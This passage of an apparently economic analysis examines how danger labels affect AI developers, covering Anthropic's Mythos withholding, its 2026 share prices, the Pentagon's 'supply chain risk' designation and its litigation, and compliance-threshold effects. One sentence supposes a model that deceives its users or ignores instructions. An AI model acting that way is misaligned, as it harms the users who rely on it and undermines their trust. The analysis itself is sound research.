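Mythos can't have caused most of that rise just by proving that Anthropic was at the frontier, because investors were already almost certain of that. In the example above, a laboratory in that position gains about 4% from a label. Mythos may have led investors to value frontier laboratories more highly. But Anthropic's revenue was also growing extremely fast, and the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label was pushing its valuation down over the same months, so two valuations aren't enough to separate these effects.

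### "Fear-based marketing"

Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman called the restriction "clearly incredible marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he compared Anthropic to someone who has built a bomb, is about to drop it on you, and offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He also suggested some people use safety as a reason to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and said OpenAI would lean toward releasing its models more widely.

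Altman had an obvious interest in criticizing a competitor, and OpenAI had faced much the same accusation over GPT-2. Access was also partly free at first, because Anthropic had promised the partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model. But the program became part of what the company sells. Security teams can now apply for one of three levels of access, all of which include Anthropic's most capable models.

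Anthropic's defenders reply that Mythos could do what the company claimed. The evidence supports them, so the warning wasn't a bluff, but it could still have been marketing. A true claim is usually a better advertisement than a false one, and Anthropic could have been sincerely worried about the model and still have benefited from saying so.

They also argue that a company looking for publicity would not give up revenue by withholding a model. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a sacrifice is good evidence of quality only if it is harder for someone who lacks that quality. A degree can signal ability, for instance, because a weak student finds it harder to earn one. But withholding a model is easier for a laboratory whose model is worse. If a laboratory with an outstanding model would earn $2 billion from it in six months, and one with a mediocre model would earn $200 million,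 the second gives up a tenth as much by withholding its model. A developer short of chips gives up even less, because it could not have served many more customers anyway.

The Mythos warning was credible because outsiders had access to the model. If the laboratory had been bluffing, security experts at the 50 organizations that received the model would have found it disappointing and soon said so. With GPT-2, outsiders had the samples and the smaller versions. Investors should give a warning much less weight if the developer withholds the model from everyone and describes its capabilities in a blog post.

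Unlike ordinary advertisements, Anthropic's warnings also risked government restrictions, because it is hard to persuade customers that a model is exceptionally dangerous without persuading the government too. By June 2026 the company faced US export restrictions on two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though officials presumably had their own sources of information. Apple could joke about the restrictions on its desktop computer because nobody seriously feared the machine.

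### Do warnings attract people?

Altman's accusation depends on the idea that frightening people can make them want a product. Psychologists have tested this idea with other products. They distinguish a "forbidden fruit" effect, in which a warning makes something more appealing because people resent being told to avoid it, from a "tainted fruit" effect, in which people believe the warning and want the product less.

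Bushman and Stack (1996), in *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit*, had students read descriptions of violent television films and rate how much they wanted to watch them. Warnings about the violence increased their interest. Ten years later, Bushman found the same effect in about 900 people aged nine and older. In that study, labels that only described the violence, without advising discretion, did not attract viewers the way warnings did. Bijvank, Konijn and colleagues (2009) asked 310 Dutch children and teenagers to rate video games from descriptions, and found that restrictive age labels and symbols for violent content made the games more attractive.

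Cigarette warnings seem to work as intended. Noel Brewer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 2,149 American smokers to carry packs with either picture warnings or the usual text-only ones for four weeks. About 40% of those with the pictures tried to quit during the trial, compared with 34% of the others.

A violent film contains what its audience may be looking for, and watching it feels safe, whereas smokers don't want lung cancer and are the ones who get it. If this difference explains the results, a warning that a model is very good at finding software flaws should attract security teams, who want that skill, while a warning that a model deceives its users or ignores instructions should put customers off, because they would suffer the consequences.

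Warnings may also build trust. Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013) found that warnings about side effects could increase sales if the customer bought or received the product some time after seeing the warning. People seemed to forget the danger and remember that the advertisement had been honest. A developer that keeps warning about its own technology might gain a similar reputation for honesty.

These experiments are only loosely relevant to investors. Most of them measured what students and children said they wanted, with no money at stake, and a bank choosing an AI supplier can run its own tests. The experiments make it plausible that a warning attracts some buyers, but not that it adds billions to a company's value.

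### Anthropic's shares in November and December 2026

Anthropic's shares have had a public price since 19 November 2026, when the company listed on the Nasdaq. It sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group, published a statement signed by many prominent people that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the bitter split behind the statement, between the company and the safety movement that had helped to create it.

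The statement came from critics, so it was not strictly a danger label, but investors could learn from it in the same way. Its effect cannot be measured because there was no market price on 17 November to compare with. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, on a day when the Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Banks usually price new shares below what they expect them to trade at, so a first-day rise is normal and the 17% is not an abnormal return.

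Anthropic itself had also warned investors. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that the risks listed in its prospectus began with "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic's leaders had been saying this for years, so the warning was hardly new. But the offering shows that a company can give such a warning and still raise a record sum.

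The table gives the closing prices that followed. Those marked "about" are worked out from reported percentage changes.

| Date | Closing price | Change from previous session | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | about $88.90 | −8.5% | Technology shares were selling off |
| 23 November | about $87.50 | −1.6% | Other AI shares jumped as Jensen Huang returned to run Nvidia |
| 24 November | about $81.80 | −6.5% | Axios reported employees' fears; AI shares fell together |
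| 27 November | $91.88 | +11.0% | The wider market recovered |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +15.9% | Training delay, encryption rumors, purchases by index funds |
| 3 December | about $121 | +13.7% over three sessions | Official warnings about encryption |

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described internal debates about the models, which many employees no longer believed could be released safely. Axios published the story at 5:45 a.m. New York time, almost four hours before trading began, so investors could react to it when the market opened.

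The report was good news for shareholders because it suggested that Anthropic was further ahead than its products showed, but bad news because it also suggested that the company might be unable to sell what it had built. A model used only inside the company can speed up research, but it brings in no subscription revenue. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

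The shares fell below $83 for the first time that morning and at one point were down about 13% on the day. They closed 6.5% lower, according to a headline from 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高* (2026). At the morning's price of $82.78, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, so the day's fall removed roughly $100 billion of its value.

The Axios report probably did not cause the drop in Anthropic's shares. Choe (2026), in *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market*, described a general fall in AI shares as the previous day's surge faded, while much of the rest of the market rose. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found no clear cause. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, described other reasons for investors to worry, including a possible slowdown in data-center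 construction and stock sales by Dario and Daniela Amodei, the company's chief executive and president, who each sold more than $280 million of stock in the offering.

Anthropic had done worse, relative to the market, the day before. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, noted the shares' slide on 23 November, when the Nasdaq 100 index was up 5.8%. If Anthropic's shares normally moved twice as much as the index, they should have gained 11.6% that day. Instead they lost 1.6%, an abnormal return of about −13%, before Axios had published anything. The doubling is a guess, because the shares had traded for only three days.

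Ordinary volatility was also high, with a standard deviation of almost 10 percentage points across the six daily changes from 20 to 30 November. To be reasonably sure that one day's news had moved the shares, an analyst would need to see an abnormal return of about 20%, or more than $300 billion. The Axios report could therefore have raised or lowered the value of the shares by $100 billion, and the analyst could not have detected it.

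Several reporters connected the rise on 30 November with how dangerous or capable Anthropic's models were. Associated Press' *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) reported it alongside the news that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. A delay ought to lower the value of a company in a race, but investors might welcome it if they took it as a sign that the next model would be strong or thought it made a disaster less likely.

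Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, attributed most of the stock's rise to rumors that Anthropic's AI had found a way to break widely used encryption. Reuters had reported that day that the company planned an announcement about post-quantum encryption, the newer kind meant to withstand quantum computers. The announcement the next day was less alarming than the rumors. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic AI tests future encryption limits*, reported that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical shortcut in the post-quantum standards and that experts urged companies to keep upgrading to them.

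Anthropic's shares still reached another record on 3 December, as US agencies said recent advances in AI and cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption in use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). Shares in cybersecurity companies, the shelter builders in Altman's comparison, also rose. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were up more than 12% during the day and Cloudflare almost 14%, according to 东方财富网's *AI叙事聚焦安全！Anthropic股价新高 DeepSeek也发声了* (2026).

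These moves fit the pattern in the experiments. Investors seemed untroubled by a danger that also showed a skill customers might pay for, and the shares had fallen on the day investors read about models that might never be sold. But there were other reasons for Anthropic's shares to rise. The index company MSCI added them to its global indexes at the close on 30 November, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. 赵 (2026), in *周五反弹扭转全周跌势 Anthropic单日涨11%收复发行价*, also pointed to expectations that the Nasdaq 100 would soon include the company, and to its annualized revenue of $81 billion at the end of October. Technology shares were recovering too, although the Nasdaq Composite's 1.4% gain on 30 November explains little of Anthropic's 15.9%.

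On 4 December the shares reached $124.17 soon after the opening and fell to $114.44 by 9:47, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). That 7.8% drop took at most 17 minutes and was larger than the full-day loss on the day of the Axios report.

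## The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label on Anthropic

In early 2026 the US government labeled Anthropic itself, rather than one of its models, a supply chain risk. This is the closest case there is to a natural experiment on an AI developer, meaning an event that researchers can study almost as if they had arranged it. The label came within days of an explicit threat, applied to one company and carried real penalties, and traders were already betting on the company's future value.

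### The dispute over military uses

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The two sides agree on most of the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted those terms for about two years, during which it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million and, after 18 months of vetting, a Top Secret clearance.

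In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Pentagon officials replied that no supplier should be able to veto lawful military operations.

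Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Hegseth was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

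The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that "we are very close here".

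### What the label forbids

Hegseth relied on two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets him exclude a supplier from the military's national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons. Section 4713 of title 41, which Congress passed in 2018, covers software and information technology more broadly. Both concern the risk that a hostile party will sabotage or tamper with a system to spy on it or disrupt it. Both also require the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

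In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) argues that Congress wrote the 2018 law with foreign companies in mind, namely the Russian software firm Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. To the company's knowledge, no official had used section 4713 before.

Hegseth's announcement went much further than either law. Anthropic trains and runs its models largely in data centers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and at least two of those companies have military contracts. If they had been forced to choose between those contracts and Anthropic's business, Anthropic could have lost most of its computing power. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) noted that the announcement, read literally, would also have cut Anthropic off from a supplier of chips it needed to survive.

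In a public statement the same day, Anthropic told its customers that the law did not allow this and that a section 3252 designation could apply only to the use of Claude on Pentagon contracts (Anthropic, 2026). According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026), the government's lawyer accepted at a hearing on 24 March that Hegseth's sentence about commercial activity had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When the judge asked why Hegseth had published it, the lawyer said he did not know.

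The lawyer also conceded that military contractors could keep using Claude in work for other customers. Under section 3252, they could even use Anthropic's coding tool on a general license to write software for a national security system. In the Washington case, the government described the section 4713 label as stricter, saying contractors may not use Anthropic's products while working on Pentagon contracts.

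In practice, Anthropic cannot sell to the Pentagon, directly or as a subcontractor. A Pentagon memo gave military offices and contractors 180 days to remove its products. The Treasury, the State Department and other civilian agencies dropped Claude because Trump ordered them to, though neither statute required it. However, a section 4713 designation can start a process that ends with exclusion across the whole government.

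### Two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. The two courts then ruled in opposite ways.

| Date in 2026 | California (section 3252 and Trump's order) | Washington (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the measures | |
| 8 April | | The court refuses to suspend the label |
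| 27 August | Lin holds the designation unlawful | |
| 25 September | | The court upholds the label, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. In a four-page memo that contained the government's whole rationale, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also raised the possibility that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. But Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the military has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government also conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, which left only its claim that the Pentagon could not trust the company.

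The Washington majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, gave that claim more weight and found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). They noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. On free speech, they found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company wanted more AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

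Lin had drawn a different lesson from one such case. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin found no sign that anyone at the agency suspected malice. The main question is whether a supplier that openly limits its product counts as the kind of hostile party Congress was worried about. Even Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI elsewhere.

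As of 20 November, the full appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear it, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The broad ban was short-lived. Lin's first order came four weeks after Hegseth's announcement, while the narrower section 4713 label has been in force since March. Evidence of the label's effect from the spring onward therefore comes from a company that had lost one large customer and was at some risk of losing more.

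### What Anthropic stood to lose

Anthropic had expected several hundred million dollars of recurring public-sector revenue in 2026, and billions a year within five years. That revenue had quadrupled between December 2025 and the end of January. After the announcement, executives told the California court that the public-sector business would shrink substantially or disappear unless the judge intervened.

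Private customers reacted too. They delayed deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars within days, some prospective clients broke off negotiations, and some existing customers canceled, according to the executives' declarations as summarized by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company to express fear or confusion. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Law firms advised government contractors to check how much they relied on Anthropic and have alternatives ready.

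Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Fortune (2026) that businesses would put "pencils down" on Anthropic projects, and called the situation a nightmare for the company. Anthropic gave the largest estimate. It told the court that if all the measures stood, its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients would fall by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

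Anthropic had an interest in giving the court a high figure, because a court will grant an injunction only to a company that faces serious harm. It had the opposite interest when it spoke to customers, and Semafor reported in March that the company insisted the designation would have little impact on its business. Both statements could be sincere, because the high figure was for a case in which Hegseth's whole ban stood and customers stayed frightened, while the reassurance was about the label within its legal limits. MetLife's lawsuit is a reason to treat the high figure with caution, since the company's shares gained far less from winning than the burden it had claimed.

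A delayed deal may also close later, and there is no public count of how many did. The Washington judges called the danger a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" when they refused to suspend the label, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Later revenue doesn't settle how much revenue the label cost Anthropic. A loss of $4 billion a year would have been about 5% of October's annualized revenue of $81 billion, and outsiders could easily miss a gap that size in a company growing so quickly.

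### What traders thought

Anthropic had no listed shares in February, but people could bet on its value. In the days after the announcement, *Mantic Monday* on the blog Astral Codex Ten tracked two markets. On Ventuals, traders buy and sell a "perpetual future", a contract with no expiry date whose price is meant to follow the company's value until it lists. On Polymarket, they bet on a yes-or-no question, and the price can be read as a probability.

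| Market | Before | Lowest point | After the rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventuals: Anthropic's value when it lists | $550 billion | $475 billion | $550 billion |
| Polymarket: chance of a valuation of $500 billion or more in 2026 | 90% | 76% | 83% |

The Ventuals price fell by $75 billion, or about 14%, and recovered within a day or two. The Polymarket price recovered only half of its loss. Neither price ended higher than it started, so the label produced no visible reward, though Astral Codex Ten headed its account with a joke that government persecution was good for business.

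The price fell by about five times the expected loss from the narrow label. Astral Codex Ten estimated that government contracts made up about 5% of Anthropic's business and military contractors' Pentagon work about another 5%. If losing a tenth of the business meant losing a tenth of the value, the narrow label would cost $55 billion. Traders elsewhere put the chance that the designation would survive in court at 28%, so the expected loss was 0.28 × $55 billion, or about $15 billion.

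Traders probably also feared that Hegseth's ban might stand as written. If that would have destroyed 80% of Anthropic's value, or $440 billion, the other $60 billion of the fall corresponds to about a 14% chance of it happening. As lawyers explained that Hegseth had no such power, the fear faded and the price recovered. On this reading, the price rebounded because traders corrected a mistake about the law, not because they found some benefit in the label.

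Even without the fear of a total ban, the price should have settled about $15 billion below where it began. It didn't, so publicity may have produced a small gain. But $15 billion was less than 3% of the company's value, and the market was too imprecise to measure a change that small. A perpetual future on a private company can't be checked against a share price, so a few traders can move it a long way. When Anthropic listed in November, its offer price implied a value of about $1.5 trillion, almost three times what Ventuals traders had expected. Most of that error came from growth that nobody could have been sure of in March, but it is still much larger than the movement the label caused.

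Other events make the label's effect even harder to measure. Newspapers had covered the dispute since January and Hegseth made his threat three days before the deadline, so prices on 27 February may already have reflected part of the damage. The United States was also bombing Iran as the prices recovered. Traders expected Anthropic to win in court, partly because the Pentagon had said it would keep using Claude for six months and had signed a seemingly very similar contract with OpenAI. The label might have done more harm if everyone had expected it to last.

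### Investors with money at stake

Anthropic's May 2026 funding round more than doubled its valuation. The round involved much more money than the betting markets, and its investors could examine the company's accounts. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* had reported at the start of the dispute that some backers worried about harm to the brand, but if they were still worried in May, they did not demand a low price.

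On 19 May, nine days before Anthropic announced the round, Katsas and Rao questioned its lawyer closely about whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Investors who followed the case would have known that Anthropic might well lose. The round may have been largely agreed by then, but its investors evidently did not think the narrow label would ruin the company.

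Government lawyers argued in California that the measures could hardly be causing Anthropic irreparable harm if its valuation had risen. Lin replied that the increase reflected her injunction, which had restored the situation that existed before 27 February. Her reply is convincing for the broad ban, which investors could by then ignore, but less convincing for the section 4713 label, which the injunction left in place.

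None of this shows that the label caused the rise. When a company's value more than doubles in a few months, a penalty could lower that value by several percent without anyone noticing.

### Customers who liked the refusal

The best evidence of a gain comes from consumers. Claude's phone app ranked about 120th on Apple's App Store in January and reached first place on the weekend after the announcement. Astral Codex Ten attributed this to people who had heard about the standoff and admired Anthropic's position. It also quoted anonymous Reddit users who described themselves as managers at mid-sized firms. One said the dispute had tipped his company toward Claude, because a supplier willing to give up a large contract on principle would probably be careful with customers' data.

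The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. It compares apps with one another and does not show how many people downloaded Claude or paid for it. Anthropic had also run much-discussed Super Bowl advertisements in February, so much of the app's rise may have come before Hegseth's statement. Within hours of that statement, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, which gave some ChatGPT users a reason to leave that was unrelated to Anthropic's label.

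To replace $300 million in government revenue, the low end of its public-sector forecast, Anthropic would need 1.25 million new subscribers paying $20 a month for a full year. A business that chooses Claude for its whole staff is worth far more than one app user, but the evidence that the label attracted such businesses is a handful of comments on a website.

People also admired Anthropic's refusal, and the label mostly made that refusal widely known. Few people would have heard of the dispute if the Pentagon had quietly let the contract lapse, and the same publicity might have put customers off a company that had taken no stand. Anthropic's gain therefore depended on people believing that it gave up money for a principle many of them shared.

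### A label about trust

Hegseth's "supply chain risk" designation concerned the terms on which Anthropic would sell and whether the Pentagon could rely on the company. The European Commission's systemic-risk category and the National Security Agency's planned test, by contrast, concern what a model can do. An investor therefore could not learn from Hegseth's designation that Claude was more powerful than anyone had thought.

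Investors might have learned from the dispute over the label how much officials valued Anthropic's technology. Hegseth had been willing to use emergency powers to get Claude, which suggests that it was hard to replace. Semafor reported that the military had used Claude in recent operations in Venezuela and Iran, and quoted an analyst who expected its removal to be "painful". In April, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency and NASA began to deploy Mythos while the Pentagon was still defending the designation in court. All of this was good news about Anthropic's technology and came from officials who wanted the product, but investors learned little from it that they did not already believe.

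The penalties also differed, since a developer with a model in the European category can still sell it to everyone, while Anthropic lost the right to sell to a particular customer. This case is mostly evidence about the "lost customers" term in the sum of gains and costs. The loss seems to have been modest because the Pentagon accounted for a small share of the company's sales. A developer that depended on military contracts would have fared much worse under the same label.

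Anthropic's investors also gave it unusually strong protection. Astral Codex Ten estimated that Amazon, Google and Microsoft together had at least $100 billion at stake in the company, and expected their lobbyists to make Hegseth follow the law exactly as written. A smaller developer would have had to rely on the courts, and might have lost all its customers before the first ruling.

### Chinese companies on US blacklists

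Several publicly traded Chinese technology companies received similar designations, and their share prices give clearer evidence of the effect. In January 2021 the Pentagon put the phone maker Xiaomi on a list of companies it linked to the Chinese military, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The shares fell by about 10% the next day. The evidence for the designation was thin, and included an award the Chinese government had given Xiaomi's founder. A US judge blocked the designation in March, the shares jumped, and in May the Pentagon agreed to drop it. As with MetLife, investors valued the company less with the label than without it.

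SenseTime, which makes facial recognition software, had more help at home. On 10 December 2021, shortly before the company was due to sell shares in Hong Kong, the US Treasury put it on a list that barred Americans from investing and accused it of making software that could identify ethnic Uyghurs. SenseTime postponed the sale but relaunched it within two weeks. Its cornerstone investors, who commit to buy before an offering opens, included several Chinese state-backed funds. As a group, the cornerstone investors raised their commitment from about $450 million to about $510 million of the roughly $740 million offering. The shares closed 7% above the offer price on their first day, 30 December.

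The state-backed funds may have stepped in because Washington had singled SenseTime out, although some had planned to invest before the blacklisting. Their money mostly replaced lost American demand, since SenseTime raised about as much as it had originally hoped. A blacklisted company can expect this kind of support if its own government sees the label as an attack by a rival. Anthropic's label came from its own government, so the company had to find support among customers, investors and judges.

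## Shelter from rivals

A costly rule can leave a company better off if it hurts the company's competitors more. Many compliance costs are fixed. A safety evaluation or a legal team costs about the same whether a developer has ten thousand customers or ten million. Suppose the duties that come with a label cost $20 million a year, and that developers would otherwise keep 15% of their revenue as profit. The annual profit of a developer with $20 billion in revenue would fall from $3 billion to $2.98 billion, while that of a developer with $200 million in revenue would fall from $30 million to $10 million.

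At this point both are worse off. The large developer can gain by winning customers from the small one, which may have to raise its prices or close. If each extra dollar of sales brings the large developer 50 cents of profit, it must win $40 million of sales, a fifth of its rival's business, to recover its $20 million. It also benefits if the cost discourages new start-ups, although nobody can count how many are deterred.

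### Burdens and licenses

The example assumes that both developers pay. If the rule applies only to designated firms and the small developer isn't one of them, the large developer pays $20 million and the small one pays nothing. The small developer then has the advantage, though a tiny one, since the large developer can easily absorb a cost of 0.1% of its revenue. California's SB 53 comes close to this design, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

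If certain buyers may deal only with designated firms, the designation works as a license and gives the leaders the advantage. This happened with credit ratings. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission let brokers use ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies to calculate how much capital they needed. It recognized Moody's, S&P and Fitch immediately but only four more agencies over the next 25 years, and mergers had reduced the total to three by the end of 2000. It was hard for a newcomer to become nationally recognized while brokers couldn't use its ratings in these calculations. In 2006, Congress made it easier for agencies to qualify.

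The main AI labels don't restrict buyers in this way. The federal government's voluntary testing scheme could, if agencies started requiring models that had been through it.

### Staying under a threshold or paying to cross it

A rule that binds only large firms gives smaller ones a reason to stop growing. Suppose a developer has $499 million in revenue, makes 50 cents of profit on each extra dollar, and would have to start paying $20 million a year once its revenue passed $500 million. Growing would raise its profit only if revenue passed about $540 million, so the developer should stay just below the threshold until it can grow that much.

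US banks have done much the same. The Dodd-Frank Act set one of its thresholds at $10 billion in assets. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, lists what banks above that size face, including examinations by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, caps on card-payment fees, and annual stress tests. In *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) found that banks just below the act's thresholds grew their assets and loans more slowly.

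Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, also looked at how banks crossed the $10 billion threshold. Banks approaching it slowed their growth by taking in fewer new deposits, and their return on assets fell while they tried to stay below it. They then crossed it by buying banks that were larger and riskier than usual. Of 93 banks that had reached $8 billion before 2015, only three were still under $10 billion at the end of 2016. The results are somewhat fragile, because the estimates were no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for fixed differences between banks, although their size hardly changed.

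The threshold held back mid-sized banks for a while and then encouraged them to buy competitors. The largest banks may have benefited from the delay, but the mergers also produced bigger challengers. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) adds that thresholds attract lobbying. Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold for systemic risk was later replaced by thresholds of $100 billion and $250 billion.

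Before the crisis, some banks paid extra for mergers that took them over a size threshold. The extra payments that Brewer and Jagtiani found in eight such mergers totaled at least $15 billion and possibly as much as $23 billion. This was at least half of the total premium the buyers paid above the targets' market value. The buyers may have been paying for shelter from competition, an expected rescue or both. Evidence from the bond market suggests a rescue, because banks that crossed the threshold could then borrow at significantly lower rates, while buyers that were already above it got no such reduction from acquiring a smaller bank. But greater market power might also have reassured lenders, so this evidence isn't conclusive. The extra payment is also statistically significant only at the 10% level when measured as a percentage of the target's price. The mergers are therefore fairly good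 evidence that size was valuable, but weak evidence that it protected banks from rivals.

### Market share after the global bank list

If the G-SIB label had sheltered banks from rivals, listed banks should have taken business from unlisted ones. Goel and colleagues measured this in a 2024 update of their paper, published by the Bank of England. Between 2014 and 2018, the less profitable G-SIBs lost 4.9 percentage points of global market share across the main banking activities and the more profitable ones gained 1.8 points, for a combined loss of 3.1 points. However, the average G-SIB's loss compared with unlisted banks was too small to distinguish from chance.

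Some of the strongest banks on the list therefore did gain market share, but probably because of their profits. Goel and colleagues estimate that the more profitable G-SIBs' market share would have been 4.6 percentage points lower by 2018 if they had been only as profitable as the others. A surcharge can shelter a strong bank from weaker competitors that cannot easily meet it, even if they are on the same list. The growth of these banks also increased the risk to the public. When the pandemic hit in 2020, a market-based measure of systemic risk rose more for the profitable G-SIBs than for the less profitable ones.

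Studies of lending also suggest that rivals not on the list gained. Favara, Ivanov and Rezende (2021), in *GSIB surcharges and bank lending*, found that US banks with higher surcharges cut their loan commitments to companies relative to other banks. The companies' total borrowing did not fall, because they switched to those other banks.

Not every borrower could switch so easily. *GSIB status and corporate lending* used the *Financial Times* leak to study designation and found that it reduced syndicated loans (which several banks make together) to risky companies by 8%. Those companies then grew more slowly than similar ones that borrowed from unlisted banks. The study attributes the reduction to stricter supervision, not to the capital surcharge. A developer whose AI system is designated as dangerous could likewise lose business mainly because of closer scrutiny, even if the direct expense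 were small.

The Financial Stability Board's 2021 evaluation concluded that its reforms had reduced moral hazard and systemic risk "without material side-effects". It also reported that banks important to a single country had gained market share in the Asia-Pacific region, though Regulation Asia notes that the evaluation gave no detailed data.

### Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a better test of the fixed-cost argument, because it binds small firms as well as large ones. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for advertising, audience measurement, hosting and similar services. A week after enforcement began on 25 May 2018, the websites were using 15% fewer suppliers. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, so concentration among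 suppliers rose by 17%. Google and Facebook accounted for most of the increase.

A supplier's market share can rise when customers drop its rivals, even if its own sales don't grow. For example, if websites have 100 contracts, 30 of them with the leading supplier, and cancel 15 with its smaller rivals, the leader's share rises from 30% to about 35%. The leader may benefit later, when the websites want to buy more and have fewer suppliers to choose from.

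The number of suppliers and overall concentration had returned to their old levels by the end of 2018. Concentration was still higher, by 6.3%, only in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. Regulators fined few firms that year, and websites may have become less careful when they noticed. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group, so their figures for the first week are more reliable than those for the end of the year.

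*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) did have a comparison group. It followed 294 online publishers, some subject to the law and some not, until the end of 2019. The number of trackers (software that collects data about visitors) grew in both groups, but the law left publishers with about 15% fewer than expected from the comparison group. The recovery in supplier numbers by the end of 2018 may therefore reflect general growth in tracking, not an end to the law's effect. Johnson and colleagues' figures still suggest that the leaders' advantage was short-lived outside advertising.

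Johnson and colleagues also found that websites with few European visitors dropped more suppliers than websites with many. They suspect this is because the maximum fine depends on a firm's worldwide revenue. The AI Act's fines do too, so an AI developer with few European customers might stay out of Europe and leave the market there to the leading developers.

### What the AI duties cost

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what an early version of the AI Act would cost developers of general-purpose models. It added up the costs of internal and outside evaluations, technical documentation and a quality management system, and compared the total with the investment needed to build a model, including the chips.

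| Training compute (operations) | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
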